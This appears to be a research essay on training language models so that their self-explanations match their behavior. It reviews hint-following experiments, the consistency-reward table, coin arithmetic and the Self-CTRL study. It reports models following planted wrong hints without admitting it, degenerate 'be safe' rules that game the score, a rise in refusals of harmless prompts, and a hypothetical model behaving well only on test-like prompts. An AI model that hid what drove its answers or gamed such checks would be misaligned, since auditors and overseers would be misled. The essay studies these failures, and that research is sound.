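# When Rewarding Explanation–Behavior Consistency Changes Behavior Instead of Explanations

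## What is rewarded, and three ways to earn the reward

Language models can describe their own behavior, for example by giving a reason for an answer they have just produced or stating a rule about which requests they refuse. These descriptions are often inaccurate, and some researchers now train models to make them more accurate. One method is the *consistency reward*, a training signal that is high when a model's explanation and its behavior agree. Training can raise this reward by changing either the explanation or the behavior, and a developer who looks only at the reward cannot tell which one changed.

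*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of the disagreement. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Before each question, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and concluded that a particular option was correct. The named option was always wrong. Three small open models chose that option about 22 percent of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen that option. Llama-3.2-3B cited the expert in 0.43 percent of its explanations, Qwen3-1.7B in 1.75 percent and Qwen3-8B in 6.43 percent.

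Three larger commercial models, all since replaced by newer ones, showed the same gap, though less evenly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a wrong hint to 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5 followed the hint 74 percent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time.

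### Explanation, behavior and computation

A *cue* is text placed in a prompt to sway the answer, such as the planted sentence in these experiments. An *explanation* is what a model writes about why or how it acts. It can be a *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning a model writes before answering, a statement written after the answer, as in the expert experiment, or a general rule not tied to any single answer. *Behavior* is the answers and actions that an outside observer sees a model produce on ordinary inputs. *Computation* is the internal process that produces the behavior. No behavioral test observes computation directly, and researchers disagree about whether behavioral scores measure it at all.

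*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it. They also argue that human raters should not grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need it. They want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as yes or no, since any explanation leaves something out and will be wrong on some inputs.

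If raters cannot grade faithfulness, researchers need another check. They usually use the *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, insert single words into short reasoning problems. One problem asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct whether a text implied that a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a field trip. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the new explanation used the word. Another problem asked whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. When a nearby building was described as "greyish", the model went from 99.8 percent confidence in "neutral" to 93.8 percent confidence in "yes". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground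 implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the building. Few readers would have guessed that the building's color mattered, so the test has to rely on the model's own answers and not on a reader's judgment of what should matter.

A broader check is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behavior on related inputs with the help of its explanation. The observer, called the *simulator*, can be a person or another model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues found that predictions based on the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80 percent of the time on two-way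 questions, and that this accuracy did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

A simulator can often guess the model's answer without an explanation, so prediction scores are compared with a *no-explanation baseline*, the simulator's accuracy when it does not see the explanation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, run one simulator that reads the model's reasoning and another that sees only its answer, and credit the reasoning with the difference in accuracy. An explanation can be simulatable even if the behavior it describes is not sensible. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, imagine a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would be very useful because an auditor could use it to predict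 exactly where the model will fail.

### The reward and its four cells

To train a model by reward, a developer has it produce several outputs for a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The adjustment depends only on the scores, not on what the developer hoped they would measure.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, build their reward from two yes-or-no facts. *Influence* is whether the inserted text changed the answer. *Mention* is whether the explanation cites that text. They illustrate with a question about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. The model says that Jordan did it to be helpful. Insert the word "secretly" and suppose the model now says that Jordan did it to take credit. A faithful explanation would point to the secrecy.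 If the word had left the answer alone, a faithful explanation would leave the word alone too. The reward is 1 when influence and mention agree and 0 when they do not:

| | Explanation cites the cue | Explanation omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue changed the answer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Cue did not change the answer** | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row matters because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, a model could get a perfect score on a test confined to the top row by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation. Its explanations would cite every influential word but wouldn't tell the reader which words were influential.

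It is fairly easy to test whether a cue influences the answer by running the prompt with and without it, but deciding whether the reasoning mentions the cue takes more judgment. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user describes eating the donut her husband had saved for the morning and asks whether it was really that big a deal. Hase and Potts add a line in which she says she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers "no" with that line and "yes" without it. Its chain of thought includes the fact that the user thinks the answer is no, but gives other grounds for calling the act a minor rudeness. A keyword search would count this as a mention. Hase and Potts treat the reasoning as not mentioning the user's opinion, which is fair if a mention means citing the opinion as a reason for the answer.

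Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, build this distinction into their measure by counting only reasoning that includes an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. In all 15 open-weight models they tested, such reasoning appeared less often when the preference came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message.

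The choice of detector can change the measured faithfulness rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent from three detectors applied to the same 10,276 influenced answers. Whether the detector is applied to the reasoning or the visible answer can change the rate even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4 percent of 10,506 influenced cases mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. The mention rate is 87.9 percent if the reasoning counts as the explanation and 32.9 percent if the visible answer does. A reward for faithfulness depends on the same choices, and a model in training will adapt to the particular detector used.

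### Three routes to a full score

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts, each with a cue. The cue changes the answer in 350 of them, and the explanation mentions the cue in only 40 of those 350 and in none of the other prompts. The explanation therefore matches the model's behavior in those 40 cases and in the 650 where the cue had no effect and wasn't mentioned, so the model earns 690 points out of 1,000.

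These proportions are realistic. The cues Hase and Potts used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35 percent of the time. On a separate logic task, a simulator that read the model's reasoning from before training identified 12 percent of the cases where a cue had influenced the answer.

A model that followed cues just as often but never mentioned one would still collect 650 points, compared with 690, while one that always mentioned the cue would collect only 350. Cheah and colleagues address this by balancing their data so that cues influence the model's answer on half the prompts, which means either fixed habit earns half the points.

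What remains is the 310 prompts where the cue changed the answer and the explanation omitted it. Training can remove them in quite different ways:

| | Influenced, mentioned | Influenced, omitted | Not influenced, mentioned | Not influenced, omitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 310 | 0 | 650 | 690 |
| The explanation moves | 350 | 0 | 0 | 650 | 1,000 |
| The behavior moves | 40 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 1,000 |
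| Both settle on something uninformative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the explanation changes, the model still follows the cue in 350 cases but now discloses this in all of them. When the behavior changes, the model stops following the cue in the 310 cases where it previously didn't disclose it, and its explanations disclose no more than before. In the last row, the model never follows or mentions a cue. Its explanations are accurate in leaving the cue out, but they do so on every prompt, so a reader learns nothing from the omission about any particular answer. A model that starts disclosing the cue in 100 of the 310 cases and stops following it in the other 210 also scores 1,000.

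The reward is identical in all of these cases. The correlation between influence and mention over the whole dataset, which Siegel and colleagues recommend as a measure, distinguishes them a little better. It starts at about 0.28 and is undefined in the last row, where neither quantity varies, so a developer would at least notice the empty result. But it equals 1 both when the explanations change and when the behavior changes. Counting how often the cue changes the answer before and after training separates all three cases. The count stays at 350 when the explanations change, falls to 40 when the behavior changes, and falls to zero in the last row.

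The same choice arises when the explanation is a general rule. Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles requests that could elicit hate speech, and it replied that it would not generate content promoting discrimination. But when asked to read university applicants' statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the school's "traditional values", it offered to help. A panel of judge models scored the consistency of rule and response at zero. After training that updated only the behavior, the model refused the request. After training that updated only the explanation, the model still offered to help, and its rule had shrunk to a short list of extreme items such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. Both versions scored a perfect 1.00. The shorter rule no longer contradicts the model's behavior, which is some improvement, but it barely covers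 hate speech, which the question was about.

Pres and colleagues also found that, without safeguards, their models often drifted toward an empty explanation, reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That rule fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues add that a model that claims to refuse everything, and does so, is perfectly consistent.

### Why it matters which side moves

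Many people read explanations to find faults. An auditor wants to know whether a model defers to supposed experts, and a developer wants to know what to fix. If training changes the explanations, these readers gain 310 admissions that were missing before and can now see the fault. If training changes the behavior, the fault is gone from the tested prompts, but the explanations are no better at revealing faults than they were. If a new kind of cue that training never covered then sways 100 answers, the score gives the auditor no reason to expect disclosure in more than about 11 of them, which is the old rate, so an auditor who took the perfect score as proof of candor would be worse off than one who had never seen it.

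Developers do not always intend a change in behavior, either. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) introduces its method with an example in which a model stops following a hint, even though the training was meant to teach it only to explain itself.

A change in behavior can be welcome. Few people would object if a model stopped repeating an expert's wrong answer, and when Pres and colleagues trained behavior to fit stated rules, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test fell from 15 percent to 0.5 percent. But in the same run, refusals of harmless everyday prompts rose from 1 percent to 10 percent. Following a cue can also improve accuracy. When Afolabi and colleagues hinted at the correct answer to their medical questions, all three models scored 99 or 100 percent, up from between 86 and 92 percent without hints. A model that earned its reward by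 ignoring every hint would lose that benefit. Hase and Potts take no position on whether a model should defer to a cue and ask only that it disclose this in its reasoning. For a developer with that aim, even a welcome change in the answers is a side effect, and its size depends in part on how the training signal divides between the explanation and the behavior.

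## What the form of the reward predicts

A developer can read this division off the training objective. Pres and colleagues prompt the model separately for an explanation and for a behavior, so it writes each without seeing the other. A scorer then gives the pair a consistency reward, φ, and training tries to raise the average of φ over the pairs the model produces:

average score = E[ φ(explanation, behavior) ]

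Here E stands for the average over samples.

### One score, two gradients

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train on such a reward, make each sampled pair more likely in proportion to its score. Because the model samples the explanation and the behavior independently, the probability of the pair is a product of two probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The update therefore splits into two terms:

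gradient = E[ φ × ( ∇ log P(behavior) + ∇ log P(explanation) ) ]

The symbol ∇ gives the direction to change the parameters to make an output more likely. The same φ multiplies both terms. If a model's rule is to refuse a type of request and it refuses one, training reinforces both the rule and the refusal. If it complies instead, the pair scores poorly, but φ doesn't show whether the rule or the response was wrong.

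Pres and colleagues choose whether to train behavior or explanations by dropping one of the two terms. *Behavior training* keeps only the behavior term, and *explanation training* keeps only the explanation term. To blend them, they add λ times the behavior term to (1 − λ) times the explanation term, so a λ of 1 trains only behavior, 0 trains only explanations, and 0.5 weights both terms equally.

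In practice, they sample several candidate explanations and score each against one reference behavior. They also sample several candidate behaviors and score each against one reference explanation. Their general method uses the model's most probable output as the reference. But for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable string of 100 independent flips is 100 heads, and the explanation that best fits that string puts the rate of heads at 100 percent. Their coin experiment uses a randomly sampled string instead.

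### What the coin example shows

The coin experiment is simple enough to work out on paper. The model learns to write strings of heads and tails for named coins, each with its own rate of heads, and a separate prompt asks it for a coin's rate. The score is the average log probability of the flips under the stated rate. If the model produces heads at rate q and states a rate p, the expected score per flip is

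q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = −H(q) − D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the flips, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It is 0 for a coin that always lands the same way and 0.693 for a fair one. D(q‖p) is the divergence of q from p, the penalty for stating the wrong rate, which is 0 when p equals q. The stated rate affects only the divergence, so explanation training can increase the reward only by making the statement more accurate. Behavior training changes the flips, which affect both terms, so it can also increase the reward by making the coin more predictable.

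| What training can change | Best result | Expected score per flip |
|---|---|---|
| The statement, with flips at 70 percent heads | State 0.7 | −0.611 |
| The flips, with the statement at 0.7 | All heads | −0.357 |
| Both | A coin that never varies, with its rate stated correctly | 0 |

In the middle row, training behavior to fit a stated rate of 0.7 rewards a rate of 1 most, although the developer presumably wants 0.7. With p fixed, the expected score is linear in q. At p = 0.7, a head always scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, more than a tail, so replacing tails with heads raises the expected score until no tails are left.

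A wrong statement can also change the behavior. If the model flips 70 percent heads but states a rate of 0.4, training only the behavior pushes it toward all tails. If training can change both, the stated rate rises toward 0.7 while the share of heads falls, and the result depends on which changes faster. A stated rate of 0.5 doesn't push the flips in either direction.

A different score removes most of this pull. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the stated rate and the share of heads over n independent flips. Its average is

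(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

The second part comes from chance variation in the count, and it shrinks as n grows. For a fixed p, the best rate of heads is (np − ½)/(n − 1), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With a stated rate of 0.6, the best rate is 0.601 for 100 flips, 0.611 for 10 flips, and 0.7 for 2 flips. With a single flip, the penalty is again a straight line in q, and all heads is best. Its penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for an honest 60 percent.

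If both the statement and the flips can change, a coin that never varies is still optimal when the reward averages over 100 flips. But an accurately described coin could gain at most 0.0025 by becoming constant, while a ten-point error in the statement lowers the reward by 0.01. The model could also earn a perfect score without changing the rate. It writes all 100 flips as one string, so it could produce exactly 60 heads every time for a 60% coin, but the flips would no longer be independent.

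Many rewards for language models are closer to the single-flip case. In Pres and colleagues' refusal experiment, for instance, the judges decide whether one response complies with one rule. If a model refuses a borderline request 60 percent of the time, no rule that predicts a definite answer can match every response. The model can raise its score by always refusing.

Unlike the coin score, this compliance score also has no built-in penalty for vagueness. Stating 0.5 for every coin is a vague answer, and it lowers the coin score by 0.082 per flip when the true rate is 0.7. A vague rule such as "be safe" receives no penalty if the judges find that each response complies with it. Pres and colleagues first had the judges estimate how likely each response was under the rule, which would have kept the penalty, but the estimates varied too little to train on. They call the switch to compliance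 judgments their biggest limitation. To compensate, they prompt for specific criteria and use judges with conflicting ethical views, who are less likely to agree on a loose reading.

### When the score is yes or no

The same reasoning applies to a reward for agreement between influence and mention. Suppose a cue changes the answer with probability a, the explanation mentions the cue with probability m, and the two are unrelated. The average score is

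am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

The score changes at a rate of 2m − 1 as a rises and 2a − 1 as m rises. With influence (a) at 35 percent and mention (m) at 4 percent, about the rates in the 1,000-prompt example above, these slopes are −0.92 and −0.30. Both are negative, so training favors a model that neither follows cues nor mentions them.

Behavior would also change before the explanations do. A policy gradient can only reinforce differences between samples, and when a model almost never mentions the cue, there are few differences in the explanations to reinforce. The initial pull on behavior is about 18 times the pull on the explanation, measured on the log-odds of each output. Rescaling the scores within each group of samples, as Pres and colleagues do, would narrow this gap without changing the direction of either pull.

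Balancing the data so that cues influence half the answers, as Cheah and colleagues do, sets the explanation's slope to zero. The slope for behavior is still −0.92, so balancing does not protect behavior if the reward can affect it.

All of this assumes that whether an explanation mentions a cue is unrelated to whether the cue influenced the answer. If the model can tell when a cue has swayed it, its explanations can earn the full reward with no change in behavior. The outcome therefore depends partly on how well the model can identify the causes of its own answers, which the reward does not measure separately. If the model does this poorly, changing its answers is easier than making its explanations accurate.

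### Forecasters who influence what they forecast

Statisticians and economists have studied a similar problem in forecasting. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they predict. They give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

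They distinguish two ways for a predictor to be good. A *performatively stable* predictor is the best one for the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest error when its influence on the data is also counted. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is then the coin's actual chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.833, although the actual chance is then only 0.767. The optimal forecast has an average squared error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable one, because it makes the coin less random.

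Explanation training targets the stable forecast, while training both sides targets the optimal one. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in some settings, methods that find stable points converge to the point with the highest performative error. The coin model has a simple version of this problem. A stated rate of 0.5 is exactly right for a fair coin, but it scores −0.693, so a developer who compares models by score would rank it below every other accurately described coin.

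Perdomo and colleagues also prove two results for a loss with smoothness β and curvature at least γ, when the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model's parameters. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. All stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how steeply the loss changes with the data. The losses of large neural networks don't meet the curvature assumption, so neither guarantee carries over to language models, although the distinction between stable and optimal points still applies.

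Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters who report probabilities. A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting the probabilities they believe, provided that the report has no effect on the outcome. The log score in the coin experiment is one such rule. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, and they prove several results about forecasts that do have an effect:

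- For every strictly proper rule, and every honest forecast that gives each outcome some chance, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only honest one and a dishonest forecast scores higher. This holds even when the world dampens the forecast's influence.
- If the relation between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and randomly, under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it rules some outcome out entirely.
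- With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. The price is that errors at some probabilities must matter exponentially more than errors at others.
- With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. The smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

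The errors can be substantial. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100.

Even a forecaster limited to honest forecasts would prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. The newspaper could publish a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and each would be accurate once published. Under the log score, the forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both score −0.325, and the forecast of 60 percent scores −0.673. The forecaster would therefore do better with a more certain forecast, whether it makes a run likely or unlikely.

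How well these results apply depends on when the model gives its explanation. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it, so it resembles a forecast that influences its own outcome. A rule written in a separate prompt has no direct effect on the sampled response. Training connects the two only by rewarding both, and the model can then choose its behavior more freely than a forecaster can choose the outcome of an event. The theorems also assume that a forecaster reports exact probabilities and finds the best possible score. Language models mostly write prose, and training often stops well short of the optimum, so the theorems indicate which way the reward pushes a model but not how far the model will move.

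### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each has a counterpart in consistency training.

*Regressional* failures occur because a measure and a goal correlate imperfectly, so the highest scores partly reflect luck. If a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time happens to produce 73 heads in one string of 100, the stated probability that scores best on that string is 0.73. More samples reduce this error. *Extremal* failures occur when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. The constant coin and the "be safe" rule are examples because agreement is perfect but no longer indicates an informative explanation.

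A change in behavior is closest to a *causal* failure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as a case where a measure and a goal are related but neither causes the other, so acting on one may leave the other unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a model with good self-knowledge will score well on agreement between explanation and behavior, but simplifying its behavior also raises the score without adding self-knowledge.

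In an *adversarial* failure, the model manipulates the measure, for example by following its stated rules only on prompts that look like tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this case because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. The coin arithmetic does not cover it either, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way inside and outside training.

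El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether heavy optimization of a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher worsens performance on the goal. To apply this to consistency, a developer would need to know how the gap between agreement and faithfulness is distributed, which the agreement score cannot show.

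But Goodhart's law does not fully explain the coin example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. The log score measures the statement's accuracy very well when the flips are fixed, but problems arise when the flips can change too.

### Blocking one path

One remedy is to keep the same score but stop it from rewarding changes in behavior. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop the general idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. They choose a part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its goal, and score each action as if that part had developed as it would have under a default action.

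In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1 point and a short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent will still use the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident, but it has no incentive to cause this.

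Explanation training follows the same plan, with behavior as the protected part. The trainer scores each explanation against a reference behavior, and the explanation gets no reward for changing that behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues call the equivalent step for forecasters a *stop-gradient*, which treats the outcome as a constant when computing the update, even though the outcome depends on the forecast. They prove that the update is then zero exactly when the forecast is honest, if the scoring rule is sufficiently curved.

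The reference can come from the current model or from a copy saved before training. Pres and colleagues use the current model, and mention the saved copy as an alternative that would tie consistency to the original behavior. If behavior drifts during training, a reference from the current model drifts with it, though the explanations still describe the current model. A reference from the saved copy stays fixed, but the explanations may then describe how the model behaved before training.

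### Why cutting one gradient is not enough

Dropping the behavior term blocks the path only if the explanation cannot affect the behavior it is scored against, as when the two come from separate prompts. If the model writes its reasoning first and then answers in the same output, the reasoning can change the answer, and a policy gradient on the reasoning alone will still reward it for doing so. Suppose one chain of thought leads the model to ignore a cue, another leads it to follow the cue, and neither mentions the cue. The first earns a higher score, so training makes that kind of reasoning more common, and the answers change with it. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly point out that a forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome returns if the trainer applies a policy gradient to the full score, including the forecast's effect on the outcome.

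Decisions made outside the training step can also bring the incentive back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they are judged on. It calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning method does not respond to it, and *revealed* if the method does. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict on the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this trick. When Krueger and colleagues trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the trick often spread, even though the learners were trained on the same loss.

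Consistency training can include a mild form of such selection. Pres and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest consistency on validation prompts. Because that choice uses the total score, it can favor a version whose behavior has become easier to describe, even if no gradient pushed the behavior that way. Choosing among the saved versions of one run applies much weaker selection pressure than repeatedly copying the best of many learners, but a developer who compares dozens of runs by their consistency scores would increase that pressure.

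Shared parameters are a more basic problem. A language model produces explanations and behavior from the same weights, so an update that makes one explanation more likely will usually alter responses to other prompts. For a small step, the change in the log probability of a response is approximately

step size × ∇ log P(response) · (explanation gradient)

The dot product measures how much the two directions overlap. To this approximation, the response is unaffected only if the overlap is zero, and nothing in explanation training ensures that. Dropping the behavior term removes the reward for changing behavior, but behavior can still change as a side effect of training the explanations.

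Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommendation system. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it, because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Their method is safe only if the protected part of the world is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Whether a language model's behavior is stable in this sense has to be measured, and researchers have since found drift in behavior when training only explanations.

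The usual safeguard is a *behavior anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the original behavior. In the coin experiment, Pres and colleagues saved strings of flips the model made before training and penalized it for making them less likely, with a weight of 0.3. The coin arithmetic suggests that an anchor works much better against side effects than against a direct incentive. If training can change both the statement and the flips, the statement is always accurate, and the score and the anchor both count per flip, then with a weight of 0.3 a coin that starts at 70 percent heads would settle at about 98 percent. Holding it to 75 percent would take a weight of about 4. These weights do not translate directly to real training, which rescales the scores. Pres and colleagues also trained only the statements in that experiment, so the model had no direct incentive to change its flips.

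### Testable predictions

A developer can find out which side moved by saving explanations and behavior from before training and scoring them against the new ones. Applied to the 1,000-prompt example above, where the original score was 690, this gives:

| What changed | New explanations, old behavior | Old explanations, new behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 1,000 | 690 |
| The behavior | 690 | 1,000 |
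| Both, to something uninformative | 650 | 960 |

If training updates only the explanations, uses separate prompts, and does not select models by score, the gain should appear mainly in the first column. Behavior may still drift, but it should not consistently move closer to the old explanations. If it does, the reward is still affecting behavior by some route.

Training that updates both explanations and behavior should make behavior less varied, so repeated answers to the same prompt should agree more often. This effect should be strongest when the score compares one explanation with one answer, and weaker when it compares each explanation with many answers. Less varied behavior is also easier to predict without an explanation, so the no-explanation baseline should rise.

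The effect should also depend on how the model behaves before training. If it seldom mentions a cue and cannot detect when the cue has influenced its answer, a reward that can change both explanations and answers should mostly reduce the cue's influence. The same reward should produce more disclosure and less change in the answers if the model already mentions the cue in most of the cases it affects and rarely in others.

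A further test is to compare writing the explanation before the answer with writing it in a separate prompt, keeping the cues and score the same and applying updates only to the explanation. Answers should move toward agreement more when the explanation comes before the answer. If they moved equally in both designs, shared weights would explain the change better than the incentive.

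## An experiment that chose which side to update

Pres and colleagues tested their method, Self-CTRL (Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning), on two tasks. In the coin task, the explanation is a number, and a formula scores it. In the refusal task, the explanation is a rule about which requests the model refuses, and other models judge whether a response fits the rule. The researchers compared training the explanation, the behavior and both only in the refusal task. The coin task gives cleaner evidence that explanations can become more accurate, because each coin has a true rate to check them against.

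### A hundred coins

Pres and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on strings of flips for 100 named coins, with rates of heads between 10 and 90 percent. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to write a short Python function that specifies the rate. For the other 50, it saw only flips. The researchers later used 40 of those 50 coins, the experimental coins, in consistency training. They held out the remaining ten to test whether any improvement would spread to coins outside that training.

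Fine-tuning left the model able to flip the coins at roughly the right rates, but it could state the rate only for the coins it had learned to describe. The measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors in the stated rates) / (sum of squared deviations of the actual rates from their mean)

A perfect set of statements scores 1, and giving the average rate for every coin scores 0. The model's statements about the experimental coins initially scored −0.23 against its own flips, which is worse than giving the average rate every time.

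Consistency training scored ten candidate functions at a time against the model's own flips, without using the true rates. It updated only the functions and applied the behavior anchor described earlier to the flips. After about 110 updates, R² on the experimental coins rose to 0.65. Assuming the rates are spread evenly over their range, the typical error fell from about 26 percentage points to about 14. The model still can't reliably distinguish its 60 percent coins from its 70 percent coins.

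On the ten coins left out of consistency training, R² measured against the flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Pres and colleagues also trained another model directly on the true rates of the other 90 coins, and it reached 0.62 on the same ten. When R² was measured against the true rates instead, the model trained directly on rates scored slightly higher, at 0.69 versus 0.63. Ten coins are too few for either difference between the models to mean much.

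Agreement between statements and flips rose mainly because the explanations became more accurate, not because the flips changed. The R² between the stated rates and the coins' true rates, which are fixed, rose from −0.40 to 0.60 on the experimental coins. If the flips had drifted toward wrong statements, agreement with the flips would have risen but agreement with the true rates would not. However, Pres and colleagues ran only explanation training on the coins, and nobody has checked in this setting whether rewarding the flips would push a 70 percent coin toward all heads, as the arithmetic predicts.

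### Rules about what to refuse

For the refusal task, Pres and colleagues took requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models keep to stated principles, and sorted them into ten categories such as privacy, hostile communication and human control over AI. They asked Llama to describe in two or three sentences what it will and will not generate for requests in a given category, and under what conditions. Llama answered the requests themselves in separate prompts. Training used 756 requests from eight categories, and testing used the other two, hate speech and requests involving children or other vulnerable people.

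A jury of eight copies of Llama, each with different instructions, scored each pair of rule and response. Four jurors each favored readings in line with one of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics, and the other four each rejected one of those views. Each juror had to decide whether the response complied with the rule, and to answer no if the rule had nothing to do with the request. The consistency reward was the average probability the jurors gave to "yes". The jurors' opposing moral views should make loose rules score lower.

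To discourage blanket refusal, runs that updated behavior included an *engagement reward* and ordinary instruction-following examples. For the reward, another copy of Llama judged whether the response either tried to help or refused for a reason the rule could support. This judgment counted 0.4 times as much as the jury's. When only one side was being trained, an anchor held the other near its starting point, but the mixed run had no anchor.

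Pres and colleagues also trained two baselines whose judge never saw a rule and a response together. The explanation baseline rewarded a rule if Llama judged it an accurate description of its own behavior. The behavior baseline rewarded a response if Llama judged that it would endorse giving that response. If a baseline does as well as consistency training, comparing the rule with the response provided no benefit.

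### Does the rule help anyone predict the model?

The jury's score is the quantity being trained, so Pres and colleagues needed an outside test. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 400 borderline requests, 40 in each category. Gemini then predicted whether the trained model would refuse each one, once with the model's rule in view and once without. The summary measure is *normalized simulatability gain*, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define as

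gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is 1 if the explanations remove every error the simulator would otherwise make, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they mislead. Going from 70 to 85 percent accuracy counts the same as going from 90 to 95, because each removes half the errors.

Subtracting the no-explanation baseline matters a good deal when the simulator is a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that on text classification tasks, such simulators relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task, and explanations changed their predictions only a little. Mayne and colleagues average over five simulators so that the result doesn't depend only on how one model interprets explanations, but the refusal task uses Gemini as its only simulator.

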